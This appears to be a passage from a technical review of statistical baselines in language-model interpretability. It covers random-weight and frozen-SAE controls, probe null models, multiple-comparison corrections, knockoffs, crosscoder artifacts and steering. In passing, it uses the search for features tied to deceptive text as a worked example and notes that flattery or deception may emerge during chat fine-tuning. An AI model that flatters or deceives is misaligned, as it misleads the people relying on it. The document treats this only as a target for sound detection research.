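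Features without a clear output theme can still have an effect that the weights predict. In a later version of the paper, Liu and Deng used the weights to pick out features that should direct the next layer's attention, which lets a model use information from earlier tokens. They compared the effect of removing each one with that of removing another feature of similar length that was active on the same token. Removing the chosen feature changed the attention pattern more in 93% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Neither a token list nor a theme in the text would have revealed this role.

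Any disagreement rate would need a baseline, because explanations written from the same text also disagree. For a GPT-2 feature on Neuronpedia, one model wrote "phrases indicating inclusion or comparison among multiple entities", and another wrote "the word 'Among' frequently used in statistical or analytical contexts". For a feature in layer 9 of Gemma-2-9B, Neuronpedia has one explanation about scientific processes and measurements and another about physical objects and surfaces. A fair study would take features with a clear output theme, use explanations written without access to the top tokens, and ask a judge whether each explanation fits its token list. The judge would also see explanations paired with another feature's tokens, to measure chance matches, and pairs of explanations written from the same text, to measure baseline disagreement.

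## Random models and random dictionaries as baselines

An explanation can score well even when the feature reflects nothing the model learned. To find out how often this happens, researchers can run the whole analysis on a language model with random weights. They can also keep the trained model and randomise parts of the SAE, whose set of decoder directions is often called a dictionary.

### SAEs on random transformers

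Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 features for every dimension of the model's internal state, with 32 active on each token. At each size, they compared the trained model with three random ones and a noise control:

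| Version | Embedding and unembedding matrices | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step-0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Noise control | Trained, but each token enters the model as a new random vector every time it occurs | Trained |

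Heap and colleagues re-randomised weight matrices by replacing the trained values with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. This preserves the scale of the weights, which can change a lot during training. They tested the scoring pipeline with a noise control, in which a word such as "small" enters the model as a different vector each time, so no feature can track it and explanations should do no better than chance.

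For each SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features, had Llama 3.1 70B write explanations of them, and scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while those for the noise control were near chance. Detection scores were similar. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, but the gap between random and trained versions was narrower in larger models. The SAEs reconstructed the internal states of random models about as well as those of trained ones, and usually much better than those of the noise control.

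With 100 features per SAE, a small difference could go unnoticed. If the scores of individual features had a standard deviation of 0.15, a gap of less than about 0.04 between two averages would be within sampling error. The finding is therefore that an untrained model can get a high average score, though training could still make a small difference to the score.

The score also seems to drop for some faults in an SAE but not others. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with only two features per dimension and four active at a time. It was clearly worse at rebuilding the model's internal state, but its auto-interpretability scores were similar. An SAE trained on far too little text did score worse, especially in later layers.

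### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected features from random models to be simpler, and they used a measure called token entropy to check. If *p*ₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *t* in its top examples, the entropy is

H = − Σₜ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

A feature that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

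Entropy did separate the trained models from the random ones. In trained models it rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. It was high at every layer in the noise control, where features fired on all sorts of tokens for no reason, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. Plotting entropy against auto-interpretability score for individual features of Pythia-6.9B was more informative. In random models, features with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. The trained model also had features that were high on both measures. These fired on many different tokens in a way that the explanation still predicted.

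The paper's sample dashboards show nine features from the three random versions, and in the examples given, each fires on a single token: "trainers", "papers", "Fest", "lat", "small", "tasks", "Pul", "Stark" or "Christian". Their explanations often sound more abstract. The explanation for the "small" feature begins "Adjectives describing size", and someone who read only the explanation could easily think that a network with random layers had learned a concept of size. Testing the explanation on "large" and "tiny" would catch this mistake, but fuzzing would not, because "small" is an adjective describing size.

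Token entropy is a rough measure. It counts "Development" and "development" as different tokens, so a feature for one word with several spellings can look more abstract than it is. It also uses only the top examples, which tend to make a feature look too specific. A feature with low token entropy can still be real, because a trained model needs to represent which token it has just read, and an SAE that finds those representations is working correctly. The random models show only that such features can exist without any learning.

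### Why random networks score well

One explanation is that random networks preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few active features, **x** = **Dz** + **ε**, where the columns of **D** are feature directions, most entries of **z** are zero, and **ε** is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix **W** gives

**Wx** = (**WD**)**z** + **Wε**

The directions are now the columns of **WD**, but the activations **z** are the same, so an SAE may still find them. In a language model, tokens are the most obvious features of this kind. Each token is rare and has its own vector, and random layers pass that information along.

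Random networks may also create some of the structure themselves. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues passed sparse inputs and Gaussian noise through a small random network. Before the network, SAEs represented the sparse inputs with far fewer active features than the noise. The difference was much smaller for the network's outputs, which suggests that these are fairly sparse whatever the input. Heap and colleagues leave open which of the two effects matters more in a full transformer.

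Other interpretability researchers replied that the scoring pipeline explains part of the result. Features that fire on one token are the easiest to explain, so a random model with many of them gets a high average score, and the average doesn't show what else the trained model has. The entropy results support this reply, and Heap and colleagues largely agree. They say their results do not show that SAEs fail to capture anything learned. The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title is about metrics instead of SAEs, which is closer to what the experiments tested.

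Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights and found many single-token features, along with others that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as code. Auto-interpretability scores distinguished this random model from the trained one, which agrees with the larger gap that Heap and colleagues saw in small models.

Part of the reason may be the size of the SAE. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. At 64 features per dimension, the SAE for the 70-million-parameter model has 32,768 features, too few for one per token, while the SAE for the 6.9-billion-parameter model has 262,144. If random models score highly because of single-token features, SAEs trained on larger random models would have room for more of those features.

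The other contrary case is a 2024 chess study by Karvonen and colleagues, which Heap and colleagues cite. In it, SAEs extracted meaningful structure considerably better from trained chess models than from random ones. In language, a rare concept often has its own rare word. A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on where several pieces stand and need not correspond to anything sparse in the input. A random baseline is therefore likely to be high for concepts that single words identify, and lower for those that depend on how words combine.

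A different measure separated trained from random models without using explanations. EleutherAI had trained SAEs in the same way on SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, and on a copy with random weights. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares how unevenly leverage is spread among their decoder directions. A direction has high leverage if the others could not easily replace it. For the random model, the measure was within 1% of its floor at all ten layers, and for the trained model it was higher at every one. This result comes from a single pair of models, and the measure describes the dictionary as a whole, so it can't show which features to trust.

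### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained language model and put the randomness in the SAE. They used three baselines:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
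- With a frozen encoder, random projections of the internal state determine when each feature fires, and the decoder learns.

In the paper's main result, the baselines roughly match fully trained SAEs on three tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing.

In the interpretability test, a form of detection, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features per SAE from their top examples and then predicted which of 100 passages activated each one. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.50. The probing test trained a classifier on a single feature, the one whose average activation differed most between texts with and without a concept such as positive sentiment. Guessing would score 0.50 on this test too.

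The editing test tries to change one fact in the model's output without changing others. Given "Paris is in France", it replaces some of the feature activations on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score is the average of how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

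The three headline numbers don't all come from the same baseline. These are the results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 features active per token and each value averaged over three random seeds:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder within cosine 0.80 of its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder within cosine 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
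| Decoder within cosine 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder nearly matches the trained SAE on interpretability and editing but falls short on probing. The frozen decoder with covariance-matched directions scores 0.69 on probing but does much worse on editing and explains far less of the variance (in another type of SAE, 0.58 against 0.85 for the fully trained version). No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything, and choosing the best baseline separately for each test makes the match look closer than it is.

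### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen decoder can learn almost nothing. Gemma-2-2B's internal state has 2,304 dimensions, and they calculate that the chance of any given direction lying within cosine 0.8 of at least one of 73,728 random starting directions is below 1 in 10^315. The SAE must therefore do well without having decoder directions close to the model's true features.

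The calculation is right, but it only rules out close alignment. If **r** is a feature's random start and **v** is any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1, the constraint allows

**d** = 0.8 **r** + 0.6 **v**

which has a cosine of 0.6 with **v**. By chance, the best of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature. A soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a great deal, and its good results don't show that random directions are enough.

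The table supports this reading for editing. An isotropic frozen decoder scores 0.56. Letting its directions move as far as cosine 0.95, which allows a learned part of up to 0.31, raises the score to 0.68, and at cosine 0.8 the decoder does as well as a fully trained one. Probing scores hardly change with the constraint, which makes probing the weaker test of whether the SAE has learned better directions.

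Korznikov and colleagues chose 0.8 because ordinary SAEs seem to stay close to their starting point early in training. After 5% of training, one SAE already explained 0.80 of the variance, against 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder directions had changed little. After 10%, the cosines between the directions and their starting points were concentrated around 0.8. They call this lazy training, meaning that small adjustments to random directions account for most of the SAE's performance. But by then a typical direction would already have had a learned part of about 0.6, which is large compared with 0.02, the standard deviation of cosines between random directions in that space.

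### How close the scores are

The editing score also needs a baseline. An edit that does nothing changes none of the targeted facts and leaves all the others alone, so it scores (0 + 1)/2, or 0.5. The frozen decoders' scores of 0.55 and 0.56 at layer 12 are therefore much closer to 0.5 than to 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same comparison at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, where the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. These near-ties are weak evidence about random features, because even the trained SAEs barely beat an edit that does nothing.

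Korznikov and colleagues made 60 comparisons on probing and editing across the two models. The trained SAE was significantly better in 41, and over half of the non-significant results came from soft-frozen decoders. The trained SAE was also better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance. One baseline for Llama explained no variance and scored exactly 0.50 on probing, so it probably failed to train. With only three seeds per setting, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

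The metrics may be too noisy to separate good SAEs from bad ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests. Korznikov and colleagues followed its probing and editing tests. Chanin advises against using two other SAEBench metrics at all because they were so unreliable. The rest varied more between repeated runs on the same SAE, and distinguished less well between SAEs, than researchers had assumed. If a test has trouble telling a well-trained SAE from a poorly trained one, trained and frozen SAEs may score the same on it even if the trained ones are better.

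The frozen encoder is the clearest reason for caution when reading activation examples. Its features fire according to random projections, yet about 30% of them scored above 0.7 for interpretability. The features' descriptions included names of sports teams. A model guessing on 100 test passages would score at least 0.7 on only about one feature in 25,000. As in the BERT study, where random directions gave clear themes, the pattern in the text is real but the direction is arbitrary. The projections are applied to the internal states of a trained model, so they still pick up some of what that model has learned.

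Probing also involves a search, since it picks the best of 73,728 features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with so many features, some will line up with any concept by chance. Comparing against a frozen SAE accounts for this search because the test picks the frozen SAE's best feature too, as in a permutation test that uses the maximum statistic.

### Two conclusions from the same experiment

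*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded in its February abstract that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The ICML 2026 abstract instead concluded that current metrics can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and offered the baselines for others to reuse. The November revision adds that the work is not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm.

The later conclusion fits the frozen baselines better. These baselines show that a high score is possible without a fully learned dictionary, but not that the fully learned dictionary is wrong.

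The stronger evidence against SAEs themselves comes from a separate experiment on synthetic data, where the true features are known. The February abstract reported that SAEs recovered 9% of the true features while explaining 71% of the variance. The ICML abstract limits this claim to three of the four SAE types tested, which recovered between 7% and 9%. The fourth type, TopK, keeps a fixed number of features active on every token. It recovered more of the true features, but this isn't conclusive because frozen versions of TopK were still competitive on Gemma.

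The synthetic features activated independently of one another, unlike features in real text, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder. They later ran the same SAE types on a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. TopK again did best, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 to 0.83 between each true feature and its closest learned direction, depending on how many features were active. The other types averaged 0.31 to 0.50.

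### Probes on 100 random models

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as whether a film review is positive, from a model's internal state. Researchers often compare its accuracy with guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares it with the accuracy of the same kind of probe on 100 random models, and calculates the p-value with the (1 + *b*)/(*B* + 1) formula. The three experiments gave different answers:

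| Label | Model and data | What the null model randomises | Layers that beat the random models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT, 1,000 sentences | The whole model | None |
| Part of speech | BERT, 500 sentences | The whole model | Middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M, place names | All layers, but not the embeddings | Final layers |

The sentiment probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. Probes on a random BERT also did well, presumably because they used the average state over the sentence, which still reflects the words it contains. A review containing "terrible" is easy to classify even if the model has learned nothing about reviews. A probe for deceptive text could succeed for the same reason if the deceptive examples use different words from the honest ones.

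BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random models grew in the later layers, so a larger experiment might well find a difference. Similarly, the layers that failed the part-of-speech test do contain information about parts of speech, but the test measures how much the trained model adds. Much of that information is available from the word itself (for example, "the" is nearly always a determiner) and survives a pass through random layers.

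The location experiment separates these contributions most clearly. Probes on Pythia's embeddings, before any layer had processed them, already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the embeddings had passed through all the random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers kept more of the information, and by the end of the model they led the random layers by about 25 standard deviations. This could still be a modest improvement in the predictions, because the standard deviation measures the spread among the 100 random models, which all shared the same embeddings and may have differed very little.

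One hundred random models are also too few to test each of BERT's 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction. The smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099, and the correction requires 0.0042, so no layer could pass, however accurate its probe. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure could declare layers positive if at least three reached the minimum p-value, because its threshold at rank 3 is 0.0125. Alternatively, standardising each layer's accuracy and recording each random model's best layer would give a valid test with the same 100 models.

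### What each null model tests

The random models in these experiments are a few of many possible null models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several, and recommends that researchers report which one they used. Together with the baselines for SAEs, they test quite different things:

| Null model | What it means if the real result is better |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The internal states carry information about the label |
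| New random vector for each token occurrence | The score depends on which words are in the text |
| Random weights throughout | Training the model made a difference |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The layers add something to the embeddings |
| One block of layers re-initialised | The training of that block made a difference |
| Partly trained model | Later training made a difference |
| Random rotation of the internal state | The result depends on particular directions, such as single neurons |
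| Frozen random decoder | Learning the SAE's directions made a difference |
| Frozen random encoder | Learning when features fire made a difference |

How useful a null model is depends on the method being tested. Rotating the internal state has no effect on an ordinary linear probe, because retraining the probe rotates its weights to match, but it would be a serious test of a claim about single neurons. Shuffled labels are the usual choice for probes, but the sentiment probes would easily pass that test even though they failed against random models.

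A model with random weights throughout has a random unembedding matrix, so its top-token lists are meaningless and too easy to beat. Random layers with trained embeddings are a much better comparison, particularly for GPT-2 small, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Because of that shared matrix, a feature can have girls' names among its top tokens just because it records that the current token is a girl's name. The same kind of feature would probably appear with random layers, which would show that training the layers wasn't needed to produce it.

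When a dictionary's decoder is frozen at random directions, its features' top tokens are exactly those of the random-direction baseline, but its learned encoder can still give those features coherent activation examples. A good explanation of when a feature fires is therefore no evidence that its token list reflects more than chance.

Some of these checks take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that rotations and shuffled labels don't require retraining the model, and that 20 random draws are enough to get a p-value below 0.05. SAE baselines take more compute because each SAE has to be trained from scratch. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end GPU per SAE, so training 20 random versions for a single layer would take about 240 hours, and 100 would take about 1,200.

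A researcher can use less compute by training one SAE on one random model and using its tens of thousands of features as the comparison. For each real feature, the researcher counts how many of the random model's features score at least as high on both token entropy and auto-interpretability. If very few do, the model's training probably contributed to the feature, although different random weights could give a somewhat different count.

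## Choosing the features linked to a behaviour

Researchers often find a feature by searching before they open its dashboard. To find features involved in deception, for example, they might take 100 deceptive passages and 100 honest ones, as in the permutation example. They would then rank all the features by how much their activations differ between the two sets and read the dashboards of the top few. The same kind of search can compare two models' answers.

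### The best of 32,768 features

Searching an SAE with 32,768 features means running 32,768 tests. If no feature really differs between the two sets, about 1,640 will still have p < 0.05, or somewhat fewer in practice because many features won't fire on any of the 200 passages. The largest difference will typically be about 4.25 standard errors from zero, which is 0.6 standard deviations with 100 passages in each set. By the usual convention 0.5 is a medium effect, so the top feature will appear to have at least a medium effect even when every difference is noise.

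False discoveries can also outnumber real effects. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives the example of an experiment with 10,000 features, of which 100 really respond to the treatment. Testing each feature at the 5% level would at best select all 100, along with 495 of the other 9,900, so 83% of the discoveries would be false.

Carlson tests every feature but allows a few false positives, controlling the probability of *k* or more. The method is similar to permutation with the maximum statistic, but the threshold comes from the *k*-th largest value in each resample instead of the largest. Larger values of *k* make it easier to detect real effects.

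As with voxels, the estimated effects of features that pass a correction will be exaggerated. Suppose that 100 of the 32,768 features differ between deceptive and honest passages, each by 0.4 standard deviations. With 200 passages, a feature needs an observed difference of at least 0.68 to pass a Bonferroni correction. Only about two of the 100 real differences pass, and their estimates average 0.73, nearly twice the true value.

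### Choosing on one sample and testing on another

Measuring on new data corrects this problem, as it does in circular analysis. On 200 new passages, the estimates for the chosen features will average 0.4, but only if the researcher reports all of them. If the researcher drops the features that fail this second test, the remaining estimates will be too high again.

But splitting a fixed amount of data reduces the number of real features found. With 400 passages, a single corrected search would find about 21 of the 100 real features. Using half of the passages to pick the top 20 features and the other half to test them would confirm about seven. When more passages are easy to write or collect, adding them is better than splitting the existing ones. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) had enough data for both steps, with 7,063 prompts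 for choosing features and another 1,755 for measuring their effects.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes HypotheSAEs, a method for finding what in a text predicts an outcome, which includes a test on held-out texts. The method trains an SAE on text embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts) and uses a lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to pick 20 features that predict the outcome. GPT-4o then describes each feature, and GPT-4o-mini marks which held-out texts fit each description. A final regression tests whether the descriptions predict the outcome, using a significance threshold of 0.0025 (0.05 divided by the 20 features).

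| Texts | Outcome | Training texts | Held-out texts | Significant, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of news headlines | Which one got more clicks | 8,800 | 4,400 | 15 |
| Restaurant reviews | Star rating | 200,000 | 10,000 | 15 |
| Speeches in Congress | Speaker's party | 114,000 | 12,000 | 15 |

Of the 60 descriptions, 45 were significant, compared with 24 for the best of three other methods. Chance alone would produce an average of 0.15 significant descriptions. The threshold only has to allow for 20 tests per data set because the search through the features used other texts.

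The individual effects are small, though. Each significant description of headlines alone had an AUC between 0.51 and 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5. All 20 together reached 0.69.

The final test is of the written description, so it can also catch a bad explanation of a good feature. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on how much an explanation can lose. Let *S* be the difference in the average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that don't, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

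*S*(description) ≥ *S*(feature) − δ

where δ is slightly more than 1 minus the description's precision or recall, whichever is lower, if the feature and the concept are both rare. For a feature with a difference of 0.25 and a description with precision and recall of 0.8, the guaranteed difference is less than 0.05. A description therefore has to be very accurate before the bound is much use, and testing it directly is safer.

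Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, argue that SAEs are especially good for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less useful for acting on known ones. Discovery is also the use that involves the most searching. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, offer a discovery toolkit based on an SAE with 65,536 features. To compare two sets of texts, it ranks features by the difference between the sets in how many texts they fire on. It then relabels the top 200 features, and a language model turns them into at most ten hypotheses. Another model checks every text for each hypothesised property.

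That check catches wrong labels, but it doesn't protect against chance differences between the two samples, because it uses the same responses that suggested the hypothesis. With 1,000 responses on each side, the largest chance difference among features that fire on a fifth of responses would be about eight percentage points, if the responses were independent. Jiang and colleagues report that Grok-4 invites further interaction 46 points more often than other frontier models and clarifies ambiguities 20 points more often, and both differences are too large to have arisen by chance in the search. They also report that one fine-tuned model uses sarcastic language five points more often than its base model. That difference could more easily be due to chance, unless sarcasm is rare in both models.

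The toolkit can also search about 2.1 billion pairs of features for those that occur together. In one test, Jiang and colleagues added ten texts with artificial correlations to 990 ordinary ones, and the method recovered the correlations. This is good evidence that it can find real correlations, but the test doesn't measure the false positive rate. One could estimate that rate by shuffling each feature's activations among the texts and counting how many pairs still pass.

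An online viewer from the interpretability company Goodfire compares the preferred and rejected answers in a data set used for training chat models. It shows which groups of features fire more on each side, with 95% confidence intervals and a warning that its *z* scores are for ranking and are not literal p-values. By default it also hides results whose sign differs between two halves of the data. This check is much weaker than a held-out test, because the ranking already uses both halves. Pure noise that reaches two standard errors in the full data has the same sign in both halves 95% of the time, and noise that reaches four almost always does. Ranking on one half and testing on the other would avoid this problem. The 95% intervals have a similar weakness, because each accounts for only one comparison and a reader may look through hundreds.

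A difference that holds up on held-out data can still be caused by something other than the behaviour. If the deceptive passages are longer than the honest ones, for example, features that respond to length will differ in every new sample. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs so that feature selection can account for such variables, but the researcher has to think of them first.

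### How knockoffs work

Two features that fire on the same passages will both differ between the deceptive and honest sets, even if only one has anything to do with deception. Knockoffs address this by testing whether a feature adds information about the label beyond what the other features provide. The procedure also controls the false discovery rate without calculating any p-values:

1. For each feature, generate a decoy, called a knockoff, without looking at the labels. The decoys must have the same joint distribution as the real features, so that swapping any feature with its decoy would leave the overall pattern of activations unchanged.
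2. Fit one model that predicts the label from all the features and all the decoys.
3. Give each feature the score *W*ⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|, where βⱼ is its coefficient in the model and β̃ⱼ is its decoy's.
4. To limit the false discovery rate to *q*, find the smallest *t* for which

   (1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

   and select every feature with a score of at least *t*.

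If a feature adds no information, it and its decoy are interchangeable in the model, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features below −*t* therefore estimates how many uninformative ones are above *t*. The added 1 makes the estimate slightly conservative. It also means that at *q* = 0.1 the procedure selects either ten or more features or none, so it could never confirm a single "deception feature" on its own.

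*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled by sentiment as positive or negative. The method needs more sentences than features to estimate how the features vary together, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. With *q* at 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. By the formula, at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

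### Are the other 75% noise?

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a feature that fires on actors' names or the past tense may track them perfectly without indicating whether a review is positive. With different labels, the same procedure would select different features.

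The procedure can reject even a feature about sentiment. If two features both fire on "terrible", neither adds much once the other is in the model, so the procedure may reject both. It can also reject features because the test isn't sensitive enough. Enkhbayar's formula uses a single number to limit how far every decoy can differ from its original, and that number has to be small when some of the features are strongly correlated. The decoys are then close copies of the originals, which makes them hard to distinguish in the model.

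The procedure seems to have missed some informative features. Of the paper's 512 scores, 332 were positive and 180 were not. Uninformative features should divide about equally between the two groups, so about 180 of the positive ones should also be uninformative, leaving about 150 that add information. That would be 30% instead of 25%. This estimate covers only the most active 1.6% of the SAE, and the rarer features might give a very different figure.

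A more basic problem is that Enkhbayar generated the decoys from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances as the real activations. The abstract acknowledges this, although the introduction says that the method makes no assumption of normality. SAE activations are never negative and are usually zero. One of the top ten features, number 26371, was active on only 5% of inputs, but a normal decoy for it would be nonzero on every input. Swapping a feature with its decoy would therefore be easy to notice, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply, and the actual false discovery rate could be above or below 10%. One could measure it by making up labels that depend on 50 known features, running the whole procedure, and calculating what fraction of the selected features are not among the 50.

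Enkhbayar's other evidence is weaker than it looks:

- The study used a single random seed. Another set of decoys would give a somewhat different list, and repeating the procedure would show which of the 129 features are stable.
- The classifier was right on 77.4% of the sentences, but these were the sentences used to train it. The text says that it used all 512 features and their decoys, though a caption says only the selected features. With 1,024 meaningless predictors and 4,096 sentences, an ordinary linear fit would be right about 72% of the time on its own training data. The classifier's penalty on large coefficients would lower this, but a held-out test would be far more informative.
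- The selected features had scores 5.4 times as large, on average, as the absolute scores of the rest. Since the scores determined the selection, some gap was inevitable. Taking the top quarter of a list of normally distributed noise gives a ratio of 2.0, and the paper treats 2 to 3 as the usual threshold for a meaningful separation.

Negative scores are expected from uninformative features, and the method uses these scores to estimate the number of false discoveries. But Enkhbayar also describes the features with the most negative scores as misleading.

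Knockoffs are still a reasonable choice despite these problems. The 129 features probably carry much more information about sentiment than 129 random features would. But they may have little effect on what the model writes. As Guo and colleagues point out, controlling selection errors doesn't test the effects of steering or removing a feature.

### Features that seem unique to one model

Corrections for chance also do not remove errors that a training method produces every time. These errors matter when researchers compare two models to find out what fine-tuning changed. Developers turn a base model, which continues text, into a chat model by training it further, and unwanted behaviour such as flattery or deception may emerge at this stage.

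A crosscoder is a kind of SAE that learns one set of features for both models. Each feature has a single activation *f*ⱼ(**x**) but two decoder directions, one per model. If the base model's direction has a length of nearly zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. The usual measure is

Δ = ½ ( 1 + ( |**d**_chat| − |**d**_base| ) / max( |**d**_chat|, |**d**_base| ) )

which is 0.5 for directions of equal length and 1 if the base direction is zero. Features with Δ of at least 0.9 count as chat-only.

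Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these features are in the base model after all. They blame the penalty that the original crosscoder uses to keep activations sparse:

*f*ⱼ(**x**) × ( |**d**_base| + |**d**_chat| )

If a concept is less important in the base model, this penalty can shrink its base direction to zero even though the base model still represents the concept. The crosscoder can also represent a shared concept with two features, one for each model, that fire on the same text. Their penalties, |**d**_base| and |**d**_chat|, add up to exactly the penalty for a single shared feature, so training does not favour the simpler version.

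To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only feature and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's internal states **h**_base:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ | β *f*ⱼ(**x**) **d**_chat − **h**_base(**x**) |²

They do the same for the chat model and divide the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the table, a feature counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

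| Fine-tuned model | Original crosscoder: unique features | Of these, false | BatchTopK: unique features | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

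More text or a stricter p-value would not have removed these false features. Minder and colleagues found similar effects in a crosscoder that other researchers had trained independently, so even a successful replication could have been misleading.

Their fix, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text, about 100 per token for Gemma. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes a useful base direction to zero, and representing a shared concept twice uses two of the kept activations instead of one.

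The new list for Gemma is much shorter, but this doesn't mean BatchTopK finds fewer real differences. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ, to match the number from the original crosscoder, and calculated a separate ratio for each of the two problems. Both ratios were below 0.2 for 301 of the BatchTopK features and only 13 of the original ones. With a cutoff of 0.4, the counts were 979 and 201. BatchTopK does better with either cutoff, but the number of "chat-specific" features depends heavily on the choice of cutoff.

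They also tested whether these features account for the chat model's behaviour. They added the features to the base model's internal state and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features with higher Δ closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the half with higher Δ did no better than the other half.

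Even the 134 features that remain for Gemma may not represent new concepts. About 40% of them fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an existing one that now appears in different places.

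## Steering and ablation with random controls in alignment findings

A search over activations finds features that are present when a behaviour occurs. Researchers then intervene on the model to find out whether those features contribute to the behaviour. For example, Minder and colleagues added chat-specific features to the base model.

### What an intervention tests

Three interventions are common. If **x** is the internal state, *f*(**x**) the feature's activation and **d** its decoder direction, scaled to length 1, they replace **x** with

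steering: **x** + α **d**

ablation: **x** − *f*(**x**) **d**

projection: **x** − (**x** · **d**) **d**

Steering adds the feature's direction whether or not the feature is active. Ablation removes only what the SAE attributes to the feature, so it does nothing where the feature is inactive. Projection removes everything along the direction, including contributions from other features.

Steering and ablation can test a dashboard reading. If a page suggests that a feature makes text sarcastic, steering with it should produce sarcasm, and ablating it should reduce sarcasm where the feature is active. The results include effects that pass through later layers, which logit weights leave out.

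Steering is almost certain to change the output in some way. A random vector is nearly at right angles to the internal state, so adding one of the same length turns the state by about 45 degrees, and adding one 0.4 times as long turns it by about 22 degrees. Later layers then receive an input unlike those they were trained on, which may change the model's behavior regardless of what the direction represents.

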